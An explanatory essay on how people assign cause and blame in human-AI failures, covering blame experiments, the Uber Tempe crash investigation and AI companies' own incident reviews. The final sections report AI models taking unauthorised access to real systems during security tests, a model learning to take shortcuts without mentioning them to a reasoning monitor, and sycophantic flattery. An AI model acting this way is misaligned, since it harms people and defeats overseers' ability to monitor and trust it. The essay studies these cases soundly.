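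## What people name as the cause when a human and an AI fail together

After a shift in the control room ends in harm, an investigator might list several conditions that were each necessary for it: a fault in the equipment, an operator who missed the fault, the tool that made her inattentive, and the company's decision to install the tool. A newspaper reader would probably name only the operator. Psychologists use the term "cause selection" for the way people pick one or two of an outcome's many necessary conditions as "the cause".

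Two people can agree on the whole causal graph of an incident and still name different factors as the cause. A reviewer with a perfect causal model could therefore name the operator as the cause, recommend her dismissal and leave the tool in use.

A causal judgement concerns how much someone or something contributed to a harm. Blame is moral criticism, and legal liability is a duty to pay or accept a penalty. Courts deciding liability normally ask, among other things, whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. One of the three can apply without another. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may cause a crash without deserving blame, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake even though nobody blames the employer.

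### An AI system that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about a fictional theft in which a user asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the result. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without the user and without the AI.

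In the first experiment, 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. About a quarter of their written explanations mentioned intention or foresight, a fifth mentioned autonomy, and slightly fewer mentioned a broken norm.

A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| What happened in the story | Causal rating: user | Causal rating: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
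|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asked for money, AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People usually favor causes that come late in a chain of events. In an earlier study of two humans who both did wrong, participants generally rated the person who carried out the act as more of a cause than the person who ordered it. When an AI carried out the order, participants rated the user who gave it as more of a cause than the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an obedient AI as having little freedom to do otherwise. Letting the AI choose both the goal and the means made no clear difference compared with letting it choose only the means.

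Participants who read about the user explicitly ordering the AI to hack thought the losses were about as unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22 out of 100). They still rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause, so the difference was not due to a belief that the theft depended more on him. A bank trying to prevent another theft would care about the AI's ability to break into accounts at least as much as about one user's bad intentions, since another user could give the same order.

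### The same act by a human and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Another 160 people took part. The human received a higher causal rating than the AI had received, or would receive, in every role:

| Role in the story | Rating when a human had the role | Rating when an AI had the role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 82 | 56 |
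| Carried out that order | 84 | 62 |
| Asked only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Chose to hack after that request | 93 | 80 |

This isn't necessarily a mistake. A person ordered to rob a bank can refuse, and if participants thought the AI could not, then the order mattered more when the AI received it. But many AI systems now refuse such requests, and a developer can change how often they do. A reviewer who assumes the AI simply obeys may never ask why it didn't refuse.

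### Developers and components

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company's safety tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants judged the company to be about as much a cause as the user, who had ordered the hacking. In the other version, the company had skipped the tests and the user had only asked for money. Participants judged the company to be about as much a cause as the AI, which did the hacking.

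The developer acted long before the theft, so its high rating goes against the preference for late causes. However, both versions described an obvious fault on its part. The experiment shows that people will look past the AI to a careless developer when told about the carelessness. It doesn't show that they would think of the developer on their own, and a typical news report of an AI failure contains nothing about pre-release tests.

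When the story included the developer, ratings of the user who had only asked for money fell, although this version also said that he had left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans.

The user's causal rating also fell when Carro and Lagnado added a component to the story instead of a person. For another group of participants, they split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user who had asked for money received an average rating of 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single thing. The language model received 69 and the tool 78. Participants rated each on a separate scale, so rating one higher did not require rating another lower. The groups were recruited at different times, but that alone is unlikely to explain such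 a large drop. An incident report that lists five software components and one operator could therefore make the operator look less important than a report of the same events that calls the software "the system".

### A loan officer with an AI colleague

People seem to have judged the human more severely in four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). The 1,801 participants read about a two-member team, either two humans or a human and an AI system, that handled loan applications at a bank. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a failure, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but nothing in the story indicated which member had made the mistake.

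Participants divided responsibility with sliders running from one team member to the other. They assigned 7 to 14 points more to the human when the other member was an AI. The gap appeared whether participants imagined being the loan officer or judged someone else, and it was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial records.

These figures compare an AI partner with a human partner, so they don't mean that people always put most of the responsibility on the human. In the first experiment, participants who imagined working with an AI took 48% of the responsibility and left 52% to the AI. Those who imagined a human colleague took 41%. Observers, however, gave about 65% to a human who worked with an AI.

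Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to autonomy. In the experiment that measured autonomy, participants saw the human as freer to act than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for just under half of the gap. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. Beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the gap.

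Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the correct answer, because participants had no evidence against either team member. That standard would be reasonable if the question were about who made the error, but it was about responsibility. A participant could sensibly think that a bank employee has a duty to check an AI's work, while the AI has no duty to check the employee's.

### An override that nobody used

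People also assign a human more of the blame if she could have taken control. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) summarizes a series of studies in which participants read about a fully autonomous system that made a serious mistake. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into another car and badly injured both drivers. Half of them learned that the car had a manual mode, which its owner had chosen not to use. They condemned the owner more than the other half did and held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. Similar stories about a surgical robot, an AI system reading X-rays and a stock-picking program produced the same pattern.

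In a further study of 454 Americans, the manual mode made participants more likely to see the human as a cause of the accident and to think she could have prevented it. This was true even when they knew the AI was less likely to make mistakes than a human driver.

They may have been right about that accident but still drawn a harmful lesson from it. Suppose self-driving cars crash on one trip in a million and human drivers crash on four in a million, usually on different trips. If a self-driving car crashes, its owner could probably have avoided that crash by driving. But if all owners responded by driving themselves, there would be four times as many crashes. We need to compare the two "do" probabilities to find out what would reduce accidents, but not to find out what would have prevented a particular one.

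The override studies concern cars that need no supervision. In a partly automated car, the driver must watch the road and take over when the automation fails, as the safety driver was supposed to do in Uber's fatal 2018 test drive in Tempe, Arizona. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants mainly blamed the driver for a crash in such a car, even though they recognized that the automation had made the crash harder for him to avoid.

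The control-room reviewer's causal model didn't include the tool's effect on attention. These participants seem to have included such an effect in theirs, and they still blamed the driver. According to the British Psychological Society's digest of the study, the researchers call the difference between the blame a driver gets and the blame he deserves a "culpability gap". The researchers argue that people should expect drivers to become distracted, because even trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods.

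### Why the experiments disagree

The results for the bank theft and the lending team are compatible, even though people named the AI as the main cause of the theft but held a loan officer more responsible when she was paired with an AI. A human who hacked the bank got a higher rating than an AI that did the same, and a human lending partner took a larger share of the responsibility than an AI partner did. The AI was rated higher than its user for the theft because participants knew that the AI had chosen to break the law and the user had not. They knew of no such choice in the lending team, and seem to have assumed by default that a human was in charge.

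Other disagreements are harder to explain. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies of 628 people in which blame depended on who had broken a norm, regardless of whether that was a human or a machine. But *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a 2019 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made a mistake. Participants were more likely to blame the human, whether she was the main driver or the backup. Carro and Lagnado also list earlier studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the machine more than they would a human.

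Control may explain much of this. Meier and colleagues studied humans and machines that acted independently, so the human could not control what the machine did. In the shared car, the human could have intervened, and in the bank theft, one party instructed the other. The manual-mode studies support this explanation because they changed only whether the human could take over. Control does not explain why people sometimes blame a self-driving car more than a human driver, but they may do so because they expect a machine to be better at avoiding accidents.

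The studies also asked different questions. Carro and Lagnado asked about causation and blame on separate scales, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues had participants divide up a fixed amount of responsibility, so anything that lowered the AI's share had to raise the human's. Meier and colleagues found that blame for one party tends to lower blame for the other, even though their scale did not require it. An investigator who asks a panel "Who was responsible?" may get a different answer from one who asks how much each person and component contributed.

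### What blame can tell a reviewer

People distinguish between causing harm and deserving blame. When the user ordered the theft, participants rated the AI 62 for causation and 47 for blame. Reviewers who excuse an AI system from moral blame should still count it among the causes and consider changing it.

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that an AI system can't be morally responsible but that reviewers can learn from the public's habit of blaming it. Killoran and Park sort complaints by what may have gone wrong. "I don't know how it works" suggests the system is too opaque. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests an institution has given it too much authority. A complaint that the system is unethical suggests it violated a norm people care about.

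Their main example is a class action that families of deceased patients brought in 2023 against the insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied necessary care, that 90% of its denials were wrong, and that the company counted on few patients appealing. UnitedHealth replies that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. The two sides are partly arguing about which step in the process caused the denials.

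Courts assign liability under legal rules rather than by asking whom the public blames. Killoran and Park point out that developers may face product liability claims, institutions that deploy an AI system may face negligence claims, and a user's own carelessness may count against them as contributory negligence. Several parties can be liable for the same harm, and a party can escape liability even if the harm would not have happened without its involvement. Still, Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so the habits seen in these experiments could influence a court.

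The proposal to use blame as a signal is reasonable for finding questions to investigate, but Killoran and Park do not test how often a type of complaint leads to the right cause. The experiments also give reason for caution, because blame shifted when a car had an unused manual mode, and causal ratings shifted when a description split an AI into two parts. Complaints about an opaque or overbearing system may reveal a real problem, but how much people blame each party is a poor guide to what would have prevented the harm.

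### Fixing the wrong part of a failed plan

The experiments so far asked people for opinions. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, instead looked at what people changed after a failure. Their participants commanded five aircraft in a naval battle game. Each minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defense and another recommended how many to use in attack. The final score depended on the whole series of decisions, so a player who lost could not easily tell which decision had caused the loss.

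Both advisers sometimes gave bad advice. The defense adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as enemies arrived, although players scored better by sending aircraft late and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late but kept their defensive strategy.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser. If they are right, this is a clear case of a misdirected reaction, but the evidence is thin. The study had only 26 players, and Parakh and Feigh had not analyzed the questionnaires that asked what players thought of each adviser. A player who attacks later may have become more cautious after losing, without any view about which advice was wrong. Parakh and Feigh also identified the better defense from the scores in the games people played, and did not prove that it was the best.

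### Whether naming a cause changes what people do next

A stronger test comes from an experiment unrelated to AI. In *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2025) studied whether people behave differently after learning that humans caused a disaster such as a heat wave. They had 3,031 online participants play two rounds of an abstract game, with a different stranger in each round.

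In each round, both players chose between a safe and a risky action. The safe action paid $1. The risky one paid $3 if the other player chose the safe action, but nothing if both took the risk. Then the computer drew a ball from an urn with 60 green and 40 red balls, and a red ball reduced both players' earnings to zero. Participants knew these odds and that about 40% of players took the risk.

A participant who took the risk and earned nothing could have lost because of the other player, the ball or both. Diekert and colleagues told some of these participants what had happened and left others in the dark. They then counted how many switched to the safe action in the second round. The results cover the 614 people who had taken the risk and earned nothing:

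| What the participant learned about her loss | Share who switched to the safe action |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | 32% |
| Both players took the risk, and the ball was green | 45% |
| The other player chose the safe action, and the ball was red | 24% |
| Both players took the risk, and the ball was red | 34% |

Learning the cause gave participants no reason to change their minds, because the second round had a new partner and a new ball, with the same odds as before. A participant who cared only about her average earnings should have kept taking the risk, which paid $1.08 on average (0.6 × 0.6 × $3), compared with $0.60 (0.6 × $1) for the safe action.

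Still, participants who learned that human choices had caused the loss were 21 percentage points more likely to switch than those who learned that chance had caused it. Luck decided which cause a participant faced, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap (p = 0.004). The evidence that telling people chance caused a loss makes them complacent is weaker, since the drop from 32% to 24% could be random variation.

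People also wanted to know the cause even when the knowledge was useless. Before the second round, participants who had taken the risk and lost bid an average of 7 cents to learn why. Others in the same position bid 9 cents after the second round, when they had no decisions left to make. People at a company may therefore feel a need to name a cause before they have the evidence.

Diekert and colleagues did not test why the attribution mattered. One likely reason is regret. If both players took the risk and the ball was green, the participant would have earned $1 by playing safe, whereas if the ball was red, she would have earned nothing whatever she did. Guilt may also have played a part, because her risky choice had hurt the other player too. Switching to the safe action cost her 48 cents on average but raised her next partner's average earnings by 72 cents.

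The "human cause" in this game thus included the participant's own decision. The equivalent in the control room would be a finding that the company's decision to install the tool contributed to the harm. Operator error is also a human cause, but a finding of operator error may leave managers thinking that nothing they did would have made a difference, much as the red ball did for the players.

The cause an incident review names could therefore influence a company's next decision, even if the review contains no new information about risk. In the original control room, the tool costs the company $340 more per shift in expected harm than it saves, or $340,000 over 1,000 shifts. Suppose the company has a 45% chance of dropping the tool if the review names the deployment choice, and a 24% chance if it names bad luck. Wrongly naming bad luck would then make the company 21 percentage points less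 likely to drop the tool, at an expected cost of 0.21 × $340,000, or about $71,000.

The percentages come from strangers playing for a few dollars, who knew the cause for certain and had no reason to distrust the people who told them. Managers reading a disputed report might respond much less, or more because lives are at stake. A wrong attribution can also push them in the other direction. If a review of the helpline named the decision to use the AI system as the cause, the company would be more likely to give up a system that was doing no worse than its staff.

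## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe and its official investigation

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Investigators had sensor logs, camera footage, phone records and 20 months to study them, while participants in the experiments on partly automated cars judged a crash from a short description.

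The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their "probable cause" and recommends changes.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was traveling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

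| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
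| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber also had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, although the company's drivers routinely saw them do so.

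Uber had limited how hard the software could brake (7 m/s², though the car was capable of about 9) and how quickly braking could increase. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking at false alarms and expected the driver to intervene, but she got no alert when the delay began. If the collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

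The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A rough calculation suggests that if it had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's braking limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber later adopted on how quickly braking could build up, the speed would have been about 24 mph.

The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, the factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in tests with a real car and a dummy, Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the system avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

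### The driver and her employer

A television show was streaming on Vasquez's phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the center console. Her last glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

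About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The second employee had noted unusual events on a laptop, and Uber thought a driver could do this alone with a new tablet. The change allowed Uber to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received a performance award.

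### Two causal graphs of the crash

These facts fit two different causal graphs. In the first, the driver's attention depends only on her:

- driver's choice to watch her phone → inattention → death ← software that did not brake in time

In the second, Uber's deployment choices make inattention likely:

- one driver per car, rare checks and automation that seldom fails → inattention → death ← software that did not brake in time ← Uber's design choices

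Both graphs imply that Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had watched the road. If the first graph is correct, Uber could solve much of the problem by hiring a more conscientious driver. But if the second is correct, a replacement who worked alone in the same car, with nobody checking on her, would probably stop watching the road too.

In both graphs, the death required failures by both the driver and the software, since either an attentive driver or timely braking would probably have prevented it. The news that the driver had been watching television was therefore no reason to suspect the software less.

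The NTSB adopted the second graph. It called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", people's tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. It based this on decades of research in settings such as air traffic control and on its investigations of earlier crashes.

Uber's own evidence is weaker. The 18 drivers show that Vasquez was not the only one to use a phone, but not how common phone use was, because supervisors usually checked footage only after someone reported a problem. Uber recorded the violations it found but not the number of checks, so nobody could calculate a rate. The checks covered periods with two employees per car and periods with one, and the NTSB did not report how many violations came from each.

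Vasquez's behavior fits either graph. She placed a phone in the console before the drive and seemed to be using it before the car reached a public road. One driver's record is not enough to tell whether she had become complacent over her earlier trips or would have watched television in any car.

### Probable cause and criminal blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department had provided weak oversight.

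The NTSB gave no rule for distinguishing a probable cause from a contributing factor. Several of these conditions may have been necessary for the death, so putting one first is a form of cause selection. The statement of probable cause mentions neither the software's misclassifications nor its limits on braking, which appear only in the longer analysis and list of findings. Someone reading only the statement could conclude that the AI system had worked properly.

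The recommendations follow the second graph much more closely. The NTSB issued six, and none was addressed to drivers. Two asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require companies that test self-driving cars to submit safety reports, and to evaluate those reports. Two asked Arizona to require and review plans for managing risks such as inattentive drivers. One asked an association of state motor vehicle officials to urge other states to do the same, and one asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system.

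Prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) took over the decision because the local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019 the office found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that it gave no further explanation. The office also recommended further investigation of Vasquez. The police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019).

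Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Her lawyers argued that she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that Uber should share the blame. If she was looking at the work app, her job helped to distract her. The NTSB had concluded that she was looking at her own phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between these accounts.

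The prosecutors' letter clearing Uber came eight months before the NTSB's report, so the report cannot have influenced their decision. Fox News, however, reported that prosecutors declined to charge Uber after the NTSB had named Vasquez's inattention as the primary cause.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on the nearest human operator, even if she had limited control over the automated system. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

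One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, but they did so because the control room displayed misleading information about the cooling water. News coverage focused on human error.

Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicized accidents. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, by contrast, people blamed the software. The operators had no way of seeing the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries.

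The early reaction in Tempe fits this description. Within about a week, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The criminal case fits too, since only Vasquez faced charges.

But Vasquez had more control than the idea of a moral crumple zone suggests. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with bad information, whereas she could have put her phone away and braked in time. Blaming her was therefore reasonable. She had no control over how Uber staffed its cars or designed its software, though, so blaming only her left out people who had made the crash more likely.

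Elish wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation, and the final report only partly fits the pattern Elish described. Its main conclusion put the operator first and left out the software, but most of its analysis was about Uber and its regulators. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt opened the meeting on the cause of the crash by calling the actions of both the software and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

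### What made the fuller account possible

The investigators had unusually good access to evidence. Uber gave them data from the whole trip and played back what the sensors had detected. Police obtained records from streaming companies. Investigators also interviewed drivers and visited the road at night, and found that visibility was much better than the car's video suggested.

These records counted against both Vasquez and Uber. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, which would have been part of her job, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Software data and Uber's staffing records revealed problems that were not visible in the video of her looking down.

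The NTSB was also independent of Uber, and it does not assign fault or legal liability. US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages, which may make companies more willing to cooperate. The NTSB still relied on the companies involved for some technical work. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were formal parties to the investigation, and Uber ran the simulation showing that its revised software would have prevented the crash.

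The NTSB also benefited from taking longer. The police chief spoke days after the crash and the prosecutor decided after a year, while the NTSB took 20 months. By then it could examine what Uber had changed as well as what had gone wrong.

### Who changed what

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It resumed with two employees in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer delayed its response for a second or discarded an object's earlier positions. Uber also set up a safety department and limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

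The NTSB closed its recommendation to the motor vehicle officials in December 2020. It closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Closing a recommendation does not necessarily mean that it was fulfilled.

The regulators did much less. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, lists both recommendations to NHTSA as open with an "unacceptable response", and both recommendations to Arizona as still awaiting a response. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in late 2019 other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had.

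Uber's changes addressed both the driver's inattention and the failure to brake, and the simulations suggest that the software changes alone would have saved Herzberg, so its reaction was neither small nor misdirected. If the second graph is right, prosecuting Vasquez was misdirected as a safety measure, because it left the next driver in the same position. That doesn't make the prosecution a mistake, since criminal law also exists to punish wrongdoing.

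NHTSA and Arizona probably did too little in response. Nobody has measured how many deaths they would prevent by reviewing safety plans, and the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules work. Still, such reviews seem practical. Pennsylvania introduced one in 2018, partly because of the Tempe crash, and all six companies testing there applied for permits though they did not have to.

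The regulators had the NTSB's full account, so a mistaken causal belief is not the obvious explanation for this inaction. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought NHTSA was reluctant to hold back innovation.

The Tempe case can't show how often single drivers stop watching or how much a second employee helps. The NTSB has drawn lessons about complacency from six investigations of automated vehicles, but these have the same limitation, since it opened each one because something had gone wrong. A better test would compare drivers' attention on ordinary trips with one and two employees in the car. Uber could have made this comparison before Herzberg died, because it had cameras in its cars both before and after it removed the second employee.

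## Three AI companies' reviews of their own failures

The NTSB, an outside agency, investigated Uber's crash. When a chatbot or an AI agent misbehaves, the company that built it usually investigates, sometimes within days. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published reviews of their own failures. OpenAI soon expanded its first explanation, and Anthropic withdrew part of one of its explanations.

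### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

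OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called this post "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer account of May 2, which he compared to a good outage postmortem, the review engineers write after a service fails.

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), revealed that some of the company's testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.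 The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

An A/B test can help show whether an update makes users happier with the answers. OpenAI mistakenly treated approval as a sign of benefit (update → approval → benefit). But flattery causes both approval and harm (approval ← flattery → harm), so approval can rise while users become worse off. OpenAI had also started rewarding the model in training for thumbs-up ratings from users, and its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on such a test whether or not it is good for people.

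Suppose 10% of updates are too flattering. In A/B tests, users approve 95% of these and 80% of sound updates, while testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flattering updates and 20% of the sound ones. If users' approval and testers' unease are independent within each group, an update that users approve and testers feel uneasy about has a 28% chance of being too flattering. The good A/B result slightly raises that chance, so a company that let it cancel out the testers' unease would under-react to the evidence of a problem.

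OpenAI was less certain about what had made the model sycophantic. It had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including the new ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Its "early assessment" was that together the changes had weakened the main training reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can cause a problem together. Suppose the main reward takes five points off a flattering answer, and two new rewards each add three. A flattering answer still loses two points if only one new reward is added, but it gains one point if both are. Removing either new reward would then solve the problem, so neither can be singled out as the cause.

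OpenAI could have tested its assessment by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, but it reported no such experiment. It said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broader effect. The company didn't need to identify the cause before acting, because restoring the old version removed every suspected change at once, but it needed a better answer before building the next update.

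OpenAI's second post expanded both the explanation and the remedies. In the first post, OpenAI promised to adjust its training, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. Offering that choice could reduce complaints without reducing harm, since some people would choose a flattering personality. In the second, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over bad behavior even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to explain small updates more fully. These measures address the release decision, which OpenAI hadn't mentioned in its first post.

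OpenAI responded weakly before the release but strongly afterwards, when it withdrew the whole update within days without waiting to find out which part had caused the problem.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

AI models in training often learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people or monitoring software can sometimes catch a shortcut by reading that reasoning.

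*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. During the run, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

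Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some set of tasks at the start, and that shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features that suggest them:

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 112 | 459 | about four times as many |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |

With the penalty, the model would take more shortcuts, and a monitor that relied on its reasoning would miss four times as many. But someone who saw only the 61% would probably conclude that the penalty had removed most of the problem.

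Knowing that silent shortcuts rose would not fully correct this reader's mistake. If she took the 61% as a fall in the number of shortcuts the model mentioned, she would expect 346 mentioned shortcuts at the end. Since 36.4% of all shortcuts were silent, she would calculate a total of 544 and conclude that shortcuts had fallen by almost half. She also needs to know that Google was counting words and to see the separate evidence from the solutions.

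The model might also have stopped mentioning hacking for another reason, such as learning to write more briefly. Google checked this against a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to disappear, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. It doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the 26% rise, because shortcuts might have become more common during training anyway.

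Google's penalty hid the sign of a problem, as the supplement hides a symptom, but Google also looked for the underlying cause. The run was small and contributed to no product, so Google had nothing to withdraw. Dragan and Popa use the case to show why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That policy preserves a warning sign, but Google still needs other methods to reduce the shortcuts themselves.

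### How Anthropic came to reject its own explanation

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The test instructions said Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude kept writing in its reasoning that its targets were simulated, so Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the model.

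In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now thought that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing with the task and had been reckless about possible harm.

Anthropic based this on an experiment in which it restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence the model saw. Nobody could do this with a human driver. If the model had simply been mistaken, clearer signs that the system was real should have made it stop. Those signs made it more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The reruns let Anthropic estimate the effect of changing the evidence, which it could not have done from a log alone.

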